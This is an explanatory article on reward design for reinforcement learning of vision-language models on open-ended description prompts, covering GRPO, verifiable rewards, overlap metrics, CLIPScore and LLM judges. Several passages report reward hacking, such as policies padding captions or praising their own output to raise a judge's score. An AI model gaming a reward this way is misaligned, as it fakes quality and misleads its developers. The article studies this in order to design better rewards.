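# Open-ended description prompts in reinforcement learning, and LLM judges as the reward

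## Rewards, checkable answers and LLM judges

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. In rough outline, a developer gives a language model a prompt, the model writes several responses, and a scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward. The model is then updated so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

If a prompt asks for 17 × 23, a few lines of code can compute the reward by checking the response for 391. Code can't check a response to "Please describe this photo" in the same way, because many different sentences would describe the photo correctly. Developers handle such description prompts (requests for free-form text about an image, video or other input) in one of three ways: some leave them out of reinforcement learning, some have a second language model grade the response, and others rebuild the task so that parts of the response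 become checkable.

All of this happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this later training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference fine-tuning moves it towards responses that people like better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, is for tasks whose answers can be checked. Preference fine-tuning often relies on a reward model, a separate network that developers train on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, to score new responses.

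### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and each response sampled from it for scoring is called a rollout. One pass through the training loop samples rollouts for each prompt in a batch, computes a reward for every rollout and updates the policy. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 scored responses per step.

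The update needs to know whether a reward is good *for that prompt*. A score of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate what score to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which uses the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt as the yardstick. Each rollout gets an advantage:

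advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the first of four rollouts is right and the others are wrong, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of about 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is about 1.73 for the right rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one, so the update raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the other three. If three rollouts were right and one wrong, each right one would have an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, because the rarer outcome is further from the mean.

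*OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-optimization methods, notes that advantage estimates depend on how one computes the standard deviation. Here, dividing the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four, as statisticians often do for samples, gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, but doesn't change the ranking.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout normally receives the same advantage, so if a long response is right in nine places and wrong in one, the update pushes all ten in the same direction. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a response's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the policy.

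If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations keep the denominator slightly above zero to avoid dividing by zero.) Lambert describes a common remedy, in which developers sample perhaps 16 responses to each question before training and keep only the questions that the model already solves 20 to 80 percent of the time.

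The formula also discards the scale of the rewards. Scores of 8, 7, 7 and 7 out of ten produce the same advantages as the group above, 1.73 and −0.58. This is harmless when answers are scored as right or wrong. But when the reward is an opinion, a one-point difference that may be noise has the same weight in that group as the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer.

### Rewards that a program can check

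A verifiable reward is one that a fixed rule or program computes. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its method keeps the training setup used for learning from preferences but replaces the reward model with a checking function. A correct response gets a fixed positive reward, and any other response gets zero. The training set had 29,946 prompts, of which about half were mathematics problems with a stored answer and the rest were instructions with constraints that code could test. The simplest check is exact match, which gives a reward of 1 if the answer equals the stored one after some cleanup of its formatting, and 0 otherwise.

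In one math competition problem from *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, an integer is "b-eautiful" if it has exactly two digits in base b and those digits add up to its square root. (81 qualifies in base 13, where its digits are 6 and 3.) The task is to find the smallest base with more than ten such integers. Solving it may take pages of reasoning, but the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and the grader compares only the boxed answer with the stored number. The grader parses the answer with algebra software, so 1/2 and 0.5 can count as the same answer.

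Multiple choice is even simpler. A physics question in the same collection gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell the states apart. The response must end with a line that gives one letter, which the program reads. But a policy that guesses at random earns the reward a quarter of the time. With two options it would be half, which is why Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) excluded datasets of two-option questions from *Vero*, an open training recipe for models that also take images.

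Those two examples come from DeepSeek-AI's evaluations, but its training rewards follow the same pattern. The company trained the policy on about 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with rewards of 1 or 0. It excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so even in mathematics the policy practised only on questions with checkable answers.

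Rewards of this kind caught on partly because they cost less. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, points out that they require neither human preference data nor a trained reward model. They also give the same response the same score every time. And they are hard to manipulate, since a confident tone or an extra paragraph has no effect on a comparison of two numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this resistance to manipulation as the reason for using rules wherever possible, with a reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. In its next project, DeepSeek-AI used no trained reward models for reasoning tasks, having seen policies exploit them in large runs.

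Some experimental evidence supports the preference for verifiable rewards. In *Tulu 3*, adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward on grade-school mathematics problems gave worse and noisier results than the verifiable reward alone. But a single training curve probably did the most to persuade people. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the DeepSeek work published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with no example solutions at this stage, using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

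A verifiable reward can still differ from the goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, rates the gap as low for mathematics, where the usual problems are misparsed answers and truncated responses, and as medium for search questions scored by word overlap, where an imprecise answer can still earn points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, adds that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality, and treats them as a complement to human feedback where quality is subjective or depends on context.

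### Images and captions

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. Many questions about images are as easy to check as arithmetic. For example, the training set in *Vero* includes a picture of a bird, the question of what kind it is, and the stored answer "Seagull", which exact match handles well. But a sixth of the set, 100,000 of 600,000 examples, is in a category for captioning and instruction following. One prompt in that category asks for a short, upbeat caption for a photo that the user is about to post on Twitter. The stored answer opens with "Step into serenity", but a good caption could use other words. Sarch and colleagues use ten reward functions, one per type of task, including an LLM judge for open-ended responses.

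An image caption may name only the main subject, while a dense caption describes the objects, their attributes, their positions and any visible text. Dense captions are often used to train other models. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *CapRL* that developers use captions at massive scale to pretrain vision-language models, which learn from image-caption pairs how words correspond to what is in a picture. They captioned five million images for this purpose with their own model, choosing a small one to keep the cost down. Text-to-image generators learn from similar pairs, with the caption as input and the image as the target. In both uses, errors in the captions become errors in the training data, and the model being trained is less likely to learn details that the captions omit.

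The example throughout is a photograph of a brown dog in a park, in mid-air catching a red frisbee, with an empty bench behind it. The prompt is "Please describe this photo."

A claim is a statement in a caption that can be true or false of the image, such as that the animal is a dog or that the frisbee is red. A hallucination is a claim that the image does not support. If the frisbee in the image is red, the caption "A dog catches a blue frisbee in a park" contains a hallucination. An omission is an important fact that the caption leaves out. The caption "A dog in a park" is accurate but omits the frisbee.

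### LLM judges, references and rubrics

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a response, and that score is used as the reward. Developers can make one by writing instructions for an existing model, whereas for a reward model they first have to collect preferences and train a scorer.

A text-only judge reads the caption but does not see the photo. If the caption says "a blue frisbee", the judge cannot tell that the frisbee is red unless its prompt includes that fact. The fact often comes from a reference, an example response written in advance by a person or a stronger model, such as "A brown dog leaps to catch a red frisbee in a park." If the reference doesn't mention a bench, the judge cannot tell whether a caption that does is more thorough or wrong. *Vero* uses a text-only judge, Qwen3-32B, which scores the response from 1 to 10, with a reference where one exists.

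A judge can give the whole caption a single score from 1 to 10, called a holistic score, or use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, often weighted, that it checks one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, places holistic scoring at one end of a range. In the middle are separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. At the other end are what it calls atomic criteria, which the judge marks only as met or not met. Chen, Han and colleagues object that a single score combines many qualities into one coarse signal and gives little indication of what to fix.

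*Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual way to score one criterion. The judge receives the prompt, the response and the criterion, and answers true or false. The reward is the criterion's weight if the answer is true and zero if it is false. Suppose the judge can see the dog photo, and the rubric gives 1 point for naming the dog, 2 for saying that it catches a frisbee, 1 for the frisbee's correct colour and 2 for making no false claim. A caption that meets every criterion earns 6. "A dog catches a blue frisbee in a park" earns 3, because it names the dog and the catch but gets the colour wrong, which is also a false claim. "A dog in a park" also earns 3, with 1 point for the dog and 2 for making no false claim.

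A hallucination and an omission get the same score here only because of the rubric's weights. Someone has to decide how bad a wrong colour is compared with a missing frisbee. A holistic judge makes the same trade-off implicitly, but a rubric writes it down so that others can read it.

Ties like this one are a problem in GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of judges as rewards in medicine and science, tracks how often two responses to the same prompt receive identical rewards, and how often all eight responses in a group do. When all eight rewards are identical, the policy learns nothing from them. A finer scoring scale would break some ties, but because the formula discards the overall size of the differences, it could also turn small, arbitrary differences in score into full-sized updates.

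Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. It can happen with any reward that stands in for the real goal, but a judge is easier to exploit than a string comparison because so many features of a text can sway a reader. Xing and colleagues report that captioning models trained against a judge can start to pad their captions or make them extremely short, depending on the judge's bias. A policy might also learn to end its description of the dog by saying that the description is accurate. The judge prompt in *Vero* explicitly penalizes that kind of self-praise.

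## Why a description has no single answer to match

Exact match suits the seagull question because the question has few correct answers. A policy that writes "gull" would miss the reward, but a developer can fix that by storing both words. One of the reward functions in *Vero* accepts any answer on a stored list. Nobody could list every correct description of the dog photo.

### Eight rollouts and one stored caption

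Suppose a stored caption has 12 words with two good substitutes each, such as "puppy" and "hound" for "dog". That gives 3¹² = 531,441 equally good sentences. If the policy picks among them at random, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts matches the stored sentence is about 1 in 66,000. A full pass through 600,000 such prompts, the size of the training set in *Vero*, would yield about nine matches. The 531,441 sentences don't include captions that begin with the park, run to three sentences or mention the bench.

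In nearly every group, then, all eight rewards are 0, so the accuracy reward gives the policy no training signal, whether its captions are excellent or completely wrong.

A real policy produces some words more often than others, so matches would be more common than this. If it chose the stored word 60 percent of the time in every slot, about one group in 58 would contain a match. But such a match wouldn't improve the captions. With one reward of 1 and seven of 0, the matching caption gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so the update reinforces one wording over seven others that describe the photo just as well.

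Other parts of the reward still affect the policy. In *Vero*, accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and formatting 0.2, and responses close to the length limit incur a deduction. If none of the eight captions matches and one of them also breaks the required format, seven rollouts earn 0.2 and one earns 0. The advantages are then 0.38 and −2.65, the same as if seven captions had been right and one wrong. A prompt like this therefore trains the policy only to follow the format and stay under the length limit.

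The accuracy term can also favour the wrong kind of answer, because short answers are easier to match by chance. With one slot instead of 12, a random choice matches a third of the time. So if the stored answers to a description prompt include the single word "dog", a policy that writes only "dog" will earn the reward far more often than one that writes a sentence. Datasets of questions about images normally have short stored answers. In VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind people, 67 percent of answers have one word and 21 percent have two, according to *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018).

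### Three sources of variety

The 12-slot example covers only paraphrase, where two captions state the same facts in different words. The most widely used data on paraphrase come from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid crowd workers for about a million captions of these photographs, and remark in *Microsoft COCO Captions* that there are "many equivalent ways to say essentially the same thing".

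People also choose different things to mention. The COCO instructions told workers to describe all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details, but left them to decide which were which. Someone captioning a photo of an elephant will probably write "elephant", whereas people use a word like "bright" inconsistently. Chen, Fang and colleagues model this with one number per word, the probability that a person uses the word when the thing it names is in the image. Suppose this probability is one in ten for the bench behind the dog. The chance that none of five reference captions mentions the bench is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so a caption that correctly mentions it will usually have no support in the references. With 40 references the chance falls to about 1.5 percent.

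The level of detail also varies. *Deep Learning Applied to Image and Text Matching* (2016) gives the example of a Flickr30K photo that one annotator might describe as people performing a musical piece and another as someone bowing on a violin. Both descriptions can be right though they share almost no words. How much descriptions differ depends on the image, and *Image Specificity* (2015) tried to measure this by comparing people's descriptions of the same image. Two sets of five descriptions did not give very consistent values, which suggests that even five captions are too few to show how much an image's captions vary.

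The third source is disagreement about the answer itself. *Visual Question* (2016) examined about 370,000 questions about real images, each answered by ten crowd workers. Most often all ten gave the same answer, but two or three different answers were also common. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019) sorts the causes into nine types, and *VQA Therapy* (2023) uses seven of them. Two of the seven, synonyms and differing levels of detail, are described above. The other five are poor images, insufficient visual evidence, difficult questions, ambiguous questions and subjective questions.

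The three sources need different fixes. A checker that recognizes synonyms would handle much of the paraphrase, and more references would help with the choice of what to mention. Neither helps if half the annotators think the dog is a Labrador and half think it is a golden retriever, because someone then has to look at the photo again. Disagreement is manageable for short questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* found that independent people agreed on 97.7 percent of them. Descriptions are harder mostly because annotators use different words and mention different things, even when all of them are right.

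### What a filter for exact match removes

Sarch and colleagues list their reasons for removing answers from their training data. One reason is that the question asks for a free-form description with no single canonical answer, and their example is "Please describe this photo." This reason appears in the part of the list that covers datasets with several annotators per question, such as VizWiz.

| Removed type | Example | Obstacle to exact match |
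|---|---|---|
| Open-ended description | "Please describe this photo" | Too many right answers |
| Ambiguous text label | "Isosceles triangle" | Several phrasings of one answer |
| Inconsistent answers | "fish", "float", "tow" | Annotators disagree |
| Multi-value answer | AC = 4, BD = 4 | Two targets in one answer |
| Composite question | "What is this? What color?" | Two questions in one prompt |
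| Type mismatch | "Italy", for a question about a person | The stored answer doesn't fit |

Most of these can be fixed without giving up exact match. A developer could split the composite question, ask for AC and BD separately, replace "Italy" with a name, or list the few ways to say "isosceles triangle". The description prompt has nothing to fix, since the question is clear and the stored answer may be good.

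Sarch and colleagues use this filter to discard description prompts from datasets that they score by matching. They keep open-ended answers in the captioning and instruction-following category, where an LLM judge scores the free-form captions. The same training run therefore includes about 50,000 prompts from three caption datasets.

### Partial credit for shared words

If a caption rarely matches the reference exactly, the obvious fix is to give partial credit for overlap. Metrics for this existed long before LLM judges, and most came from research on translation and summarization.

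BLEU, a translation metric, works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and it counts a repeated n-gram no more often than it occurs in any one reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the caption is shorter than the closest reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

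ROUGE-L, a summarization metric, uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall R, and dividing by the length of the caption gives precision P. The score combines the two:

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

The COCO evaluation sets β to 1.2, which gives recall somewhat more weight.

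Suppose the reference is "a brown dog catches a red frisbee in the park", which has ten words. The caption "a brown dog catches a blue frisbee in the park" is false, but it shares nine of those words in order, so its precision and recall are both 0.9 and its ROUGE-L is 0.90. The caption "outdoors, a chocolate-coloured puppy snatches a scarlet disc" is true, but it shares only the two instances of "a" with the reference, so its precision is 2/8, its recall is 2/10 and its ROUGE-L is 0.22. BLEU also scores the false caption higher, at 0.66, and gives the true one 0 because it shares no pair of consecutive words with the reference.

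In GRPO, this ordering determines what the policy learns. If a third rollout is "a dog in a park", which is true but omits the frisbee, its ROUGE-L is 0.50 and the group mean is 0.54. Only the false caption scores above the mean, so it is the only one of the three that the update makes more likely.

*CIDEr* (2014) introduced a captioning metric that measures agreement with a consensus of many references. It weights each n-gram by its rarity across the dataset, using the logarithm of the ratio of all images to those whose references contain the n-gram. In a set of 1,000 images, a word in every image's references gets a weight of zero, while "frisbee", if it appears in the references for ten images, gets log 100, about 4.6. The score is the average cosine similarity between the caption's weighted n-grams and those of each reference. Common n-grams such as "a" and "in the" therefore add little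 to the score, but "scarlet" still matches "red" no better than "blue" does. Another metric, METEOR, accepts synonyms, stems and paraphrases. None of the four metrics uses the image, so a true detail that no reference mentions gets no credit.

The same metrics can measure how much people's captions differ. Chen, Fang and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each test image and scored it as if a machine had written it.

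| Metric | Human caption against 5 references | Against 40 references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 0.663 | 0.880 |
| BLEU-4 (one to four words) | 0.217 | 0.471 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.854 | 0.910 |

*Learning to Describe Differences Between Pairs of Similar Images* (2018), using fewer references per image, reports even lower agreement on COCO captions, with a BLEU-4 of 0.08 and a ROUGE-L of 0.34. By this standard, the false blue frisbee caption, at 0.90, looks much better than a typical human caption. Using 40 references reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it, and few developers could pay for 40 captions per training image.

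### Captioners trained on CIDEr

Despite these problems, overlap was the standard reward for captioning for years. Researchers had trained earlier captioners to predict the next word of a human caption, then tested them on metrics such as CIDEr. This left two mismatches. The model continued from human words in training but from its own words in use, and the training objective also differed from the test metric.

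*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) addressed both with reinforcement learning. The method samples one caption at random and generates another by taking the most probable word at every step, which is the model's usual output. The sampled caption's CIDEr score minus the usual output's score serves as the advantage. Training therefore makes a sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the usual output and less likely if it scores lower. GRPO works in much the same way, but uses the group's average score instead of the usual output's score.

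The method raised the best CIDEr result on the COCO test server from 104.9 to 114.7. The extra human captions in the COCO study scored only 85.4 against five references and 91.0 against 40. The 2016 model probably outscored people because it learned the phrases on which references tend to agree, while each person wrote captions in their own way, and not because it described photographs better. CIDEr's designers had foreseen some gaming, so CIDEr-D, the variant used on the server and by Rennie and colleagues, limits the credit for repeated n-grams and penalizes captions whose length differs from the references.

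Self-critical training on CIDEr has outlasted the models it was made for, and *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) still treats it as the method to improve on. But captions have since become much longer, and *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) argues that reference metrics are a poor fit for dense captions because valid ones can differ in wording, order, length and level of detail.

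### Overlap as a reward for current models

Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, tested overlap as a baseline for their rubric-based reward. They trained vision-language models of three sizes with GRPO, using ROUGE-L overlap with dense reference captions as the reward. The references came from either PixMoCap, which is based on people's spoken descriptions, or DenseFusion, which was written by GPT-4V. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's captions with those from before GRPO, so a 50 percent win rate would mean no change. Another baseline used a holistic score from a vision-language judge that was given no reference caption.

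| Policy size (parameters) | Training set | Win rate, ROUGE-L reward | Win rate, holistic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | PixMoCap | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | DenseFusion | 58.4% | 59.2% |
| 3 billion | PixMoCap | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 billion | DenseFusion | 50.8% | 53.2% |
| 2 billion | PixMoCap | 52.2% | 57.2% |
| 2 billion | DenseFusion | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Overlap with a reference does carry some information, since the largest model clearly improved. But the gain shrinks with the size of the model, and the smallest one got worse on DenseFusion. The holistic judge did better in every row. (Its scores also come from a model, as do the win rates, which may favour it a little.)

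Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-L scores by only one to three points out of 100, from starting values between 22 and 27. A long caption can differ from its reference in so many places that a policy has little chance of matching the reference's wording.

The 3-billion-parameter model's average score on nine general benchmarks also fell, from 77.6 to 69.2 after training on PixMoCap and to 67.1 after training on DenseFusion. The 2-billion-parameter model's average fell from 72.2 to 53.1 after PixMoCap and to 60.6 after DenseFusion. Training with the holistic judge also reduced these models' general ability, but by less.

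The best evidence for overlap rewards comes from text. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took 889 pairs of chatbot responses for which a user had picked the better one, and measured how often BLEU scored that response higher. With five references written by language models, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2 percent of the time, only a few points below two strong reward models and well above the 65.1 percent from always picking the longer response. Its accuracy depended on the quality of the references. With a single reference from a strong model, BLEU matched the user's choice over 72 percent of the time, but with one from a model with half a billion parameters, the rate fell to 60.9 percent, which is worse than always picking the longer response.

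They then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, training on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's BLEU was lowest. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four instruction-following benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. It reached 45.9 with a reward model and 35.3 with random rewards. The gap between BLEU and the reward model was wider for a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 33.8 with BLEU and 36.2 with the reward model, but BLEU was slightly ahead for an 8-billion-parameter model. Human evaluators rated the models trained with BLEU and those trained with a reward model about equally. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute.

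This is a counterexample to the view that word overlap can't train a model on open-ended prompts. It probably works because GRPO only requires a ranking of the responses in a group, and chatbot responses often differ in ways that show up in their words. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. The response with a heading for each language and the right figure, 6.1 billion, gets a BLEU of 0.18, and the other gets 0.10. Rollouts for a photo caption are often more alike than these two responses. If they differ mainly in the colour of a frisbee or in a bench that the reference omits, overlap is least reliable on the differences that should guide the policy's training. BLEU also agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can be written differently.

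### Comparing the caption with the image

Another fix is to drop the reference and compare the caption with the image directly. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers that are similar if the sentence fits the image. CLIPScore uses this similarity to grade captions. This kind of reward needs no human captions, and it can give credit for "scarlet disc" as a description of a red frisbee.

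CLIP similarity is a weak measure of whether a caption combines the parts of a scene correctly. "A brown dog with a red frisbee" and "a red dog with a brown frisbee" contain the same words, and models like CLIP are not good at telling such sentences apart. *Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that policies trained on CLIP similarity so easily learn to exploit it. The paper still includes CLIP similarity among the rewards it tests, but recent work mostly uses it as a baseline. Newer rewards are based on a judge's score, on whether a reader can answer questions from the caption, or on separate checks of the caption's claims.

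One of the latest replacements, *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to describe time series, such as a chart of electricity demand. A second language model, which stays fixed, reads the description and four series printed as numbers, and has to pick the one described. A program then checks whether the pick, rather than the description, exactly matches the known answer. The test runs four times, with the true series in each position once, and the reward is proportional to the share of correct picks. The description can use any wording that lets the second model find the series.

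The reward depends heavily on the choice of the three wrong candidates. When Zhang and colleagues made them by altering the true series, such as by shuffling or reversing it, the reader found the original 72.5 percent of the time without any description. They therefore use other real series with a similar mean, spread, minimum and maximum. The same difficulty would arise with photographs. If the other three pictures showed cats, "a dog" would earn the full reward, and a caption that mentioned a blue frisbee would earn as much as one that mentioned a red frisbee.

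## The case for leaving description prompts out, and what happens without them

When nobody can reliably score the responses to a prompt, the simplest solution is to leave that prompt out of training. Several teams that publish datasets for reinforcement learning on images have done this.

### The argument for checkable answers only

A policy can learn to raise its score from an LLM judge by praising its own captions, as happened in early runs of *Vero*. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar reason for training on ViRL-39k, a dataset of about 39,000 questions with definite answers, stating that a right-or-wrong signal removes any need for "subjective, model-based judges".

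A judge also takes a lot of compute, whereas comparing two strings takes almost none. In *Vero*, about 83,000 of the 600,000 prompts need a judge. With eight rollouts per prompt, a single pass through the data takes about 667,000 judge calls. The judge has 32 billion parameters, roughly four times as many as the policy, and writes a short explanation before each score.

A judge's scores are also less stable. The judge in *Vero* generates text with some randomness, so it can give the same caption a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next.

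Leaving out description prompts would have little value if it made the policy bad at describing images. It may not, because answering questions about an image and describing it use the same visual skill. To answer "What colour is the frisbee?", the policy has to find the frisbee and recognize its colour, and a good caption requires the same. If training on such questions improves the policy's perception, its captions should improve as well.

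Removing answers that a program can't check may also improve the rest of the data. Sarch and colleagues trained policies with and without their answer filter. The filter raised the average score on knowledge and recognition, the category that includes VizWiz, from 62.5 to 64.6. It made almost no difference for charts and STEM, where the stored answers were presumably cleaner.

### How two datasets select their prompts

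In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) built ViRL-39k from public datasets and web questions. They planned to compute rewards by rule, so they kept only questions whose stored answers their rules could check. They then rephrased questions and reordered multiple-choice options for more variety, ending with 38,870 prompts.

A second filter kept, for each model size, only the questions that the untrained model got right at least once in eight attempts. This left about 16,000 prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the two larger ones. Even without the first filter, this one would remove nearly every description prompt, since a sampled caption almost never matches the stored one.

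Even checkable answers don't guarantee a useful training signal. When Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model, only about 40 percent of prompts had rollouts with different rewards at the start, and fewer than 20 percent did after 256 updates. To address this, they stored rollouts with large advantages and reused them.

In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined ViRL-39k with six other collections of questions about science, mathematics, charts and puzzles. They extracted and verified the final answers, removed near-duplicates and ended with about 74,000 prompts. Their reward is 90 percent correctness and 10 percent formatting. Newer work still relies on this kind of data. For example, *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) trains mainly on ViRL-39k and praises the filtering that removes unverifiable questions.

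Both teams found some transfer beyond the training tasks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained only on questions with images in this stage, yet the policy's average score on three text-only tests (two years of the AIME and a set of hard science questions) rose from 22.2 to 29.4. The largest model from Wang and colleagues gained 2.3 points on the core part of MEGA-Bench, a collection of more than 500 real-world tasks, and between 5.6 and 6.8 points on three mathematics benchmarks.

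These gains are mostly on questions with definite answers, and neither paper reports a dedicated captioning or chat benchmark. The closest substitute is the set of descriptive questions in CharXiv, a benchmark of scientific charts, which cover basic features such as labels. After reinforcement learning, the model from Zhang, Wu and colleagues rose from 39.7 to 46.1 on CharXiv's reasoning questions but fell from 76.1 to 73.5 on the descriptive ones. Five of six training runs from the same starting point lowered the descriptive score. The loss is small, and reading chart labels is very different from writing captions, but these results don't support the hope that description improves without description prompts.

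### Six categories and a reward for each type of answer

*Vero*, from Princeton University, is the most direct test of that hope. Sarch and colleagues started with more than 250 candidate datasets and discarded the two-option datasets, as well as those that were too small or had low-resolution images. They then read about 50 examples from each of the roughly 100 that remained and kept 59 datasets. The final mixture has 100,000 prompts in each of six categories.

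| Category | Datasets | Typical answer | How the reward is computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and text in images | 9 | Number or short text | Numeric comparison or exact match |
| STEM | 13 | Number or option letter | Numeric comparison or exact match |
| Spatial reasoning and action | 8 | Option letter, ordered list or screen action | Comparison with the stored letter, order or fields |
| Knowledge and recognition | 12 | Short text or option letter | Match with any answer on a list |
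| Grounding, counting and search | 11 | Box around an object, click or count | Overlap with the stored box, or a comparison |
| Captioning and instruction following | 6 | Caption or other free-form text | LLM judge, code checks or both |

In what Sarch and colleagues call routing, the training program chooses a reward function based on the type of answer. Several of these functions give partial credit without a judge. If a prompt asks where the surveillance cameras are, the policy writes the coordinates of boxes, and the program pairs them with the stored boxes and measures the overlap. A box can be a few pixels off and still earn the reward, but nobody knows how to program that kind of tolerance for captions.

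The last category contains three datasets of captions, one of open-ended questions about images, and two of instructions with constraints on the output, such as a length limit. Code checks those constraints, and the judge scores the rest.

### What happened without the open-ended category

Sarch and colleagues tested whether the sixth category was necessary by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly released vision-language model, with and without that category. They also trained the model on the full mixture with a different reward, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the stored answers. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks of conversation about images and instruction following.

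| Training | Prompts | Captioning and instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 64.8 |
| Five other categories, answer tags only | 500,000 | 26.8 |
| Five other categories, with format guidance | 500,000 | 47.7 |
| All six, math_verify as the reward | 600,000 | 34.3 |
| All six, supervised fine-tuning | 600,000 | 64.1 |
| All six, routed rewards | 600,000 | 70.6 |

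Training only on checkable answers cut the model's score by more than half. Sarch and colleagues report that the model ended up giving terse answers to every kind of prompt.

The reward probably explains this. In the run that scored 26.8, the policy had to put its answer between two tags, a format also used in earlier work on visual reasoning. Suppose that four rollouts for the bird question have "Seagull" between the tags and four have "The bird in this picture is a seagull." All eight are correct, but only the first four match exactly and get the accuracy reward. They have an advantage of 1 and the full sentences have −1, so the update makes full sentences less likely. Such updates recur over the 500,000 prompts, and a longer answer never gets a higher reward on any of them. When asked to describe the dog photo, the policy might then write "dog with frisbee".

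Format guidance removes part of this pressure. It instructs the policy to write a self-contained, conversational response and to put a short final answer in a box if the question has one. The checker can read the box and ignore the sentence around it, so writing a full sentence no longer lowers the reward. It doesn't raise the reward either, and the score recovered only to 47.7, still 17 points below the starting model. Because the instructions and the box were introduced together, the experiment can't show which helped more.

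Adding the sixth category with its own rewards raised the score to 70.6, above the starting model, while the other categories kept their gains.

### The right data with the wrong reward

The run with math_verify, a widely used program for checking mathematical answers, separates the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. The policy trained on all 600,000 prompts, including those for captions, but math_verify alone computed the accuracy reward for every type of answer. In Sarch and colleagues' setup, the program first compares the response with the stored answer as text, ignoring capitalization. If they differ, it looks for numbers, expressions or option letters in both and checks whether those agree.

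The captioning and instruction-following score fell from 64.8 to 34.3, which pulled the six-category average slightly below the starting model's. The other five categories all finished above the starting model, and on charts and STEM, scores with math_verify were within a point of those with the routed rewards. Training on 100,000 open-ended prompts therefore doesn't prevent such a drop if the reward doesn't score good responses above bad ones.

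The 34.3 is well below the 47.7 from leaving these prompts out and using format guidance. If the math_verify run used the same guidance, as seems likely, then scoring descriptions by matching is worse than excluding them. Sarch and colleagues don't explain why, but math_verify may have given credit by accident. For example, it might count a caption and a reference as a match because both contain the number 2, and a policy could then learn to write things that have little to do with describing the picture. This result supports the decision to remove descriptions from ViRL-39k and *OpenMMReasoner*, given that only a matching program was available to score them.

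The difference between 34.3 and 70.6 may not be due entirely to the judge, because math_verify also replaced the code that checks constraints such as length limits, and two of the six datasets in the category depend on that code. The starting model's average of 64.8 combines 58.9 on a chat benchmark, 81.8 on an instruction-following benchmark and 53.6 on one with verifiable instructions. In the main evaluation, the fully trained model scored 3.7, 5.4 and 13.0 points higher on these. More than half of the total gain came from the benchmark with verifiable instructions, which is the closest to the code checks.

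### Training on one category at a time

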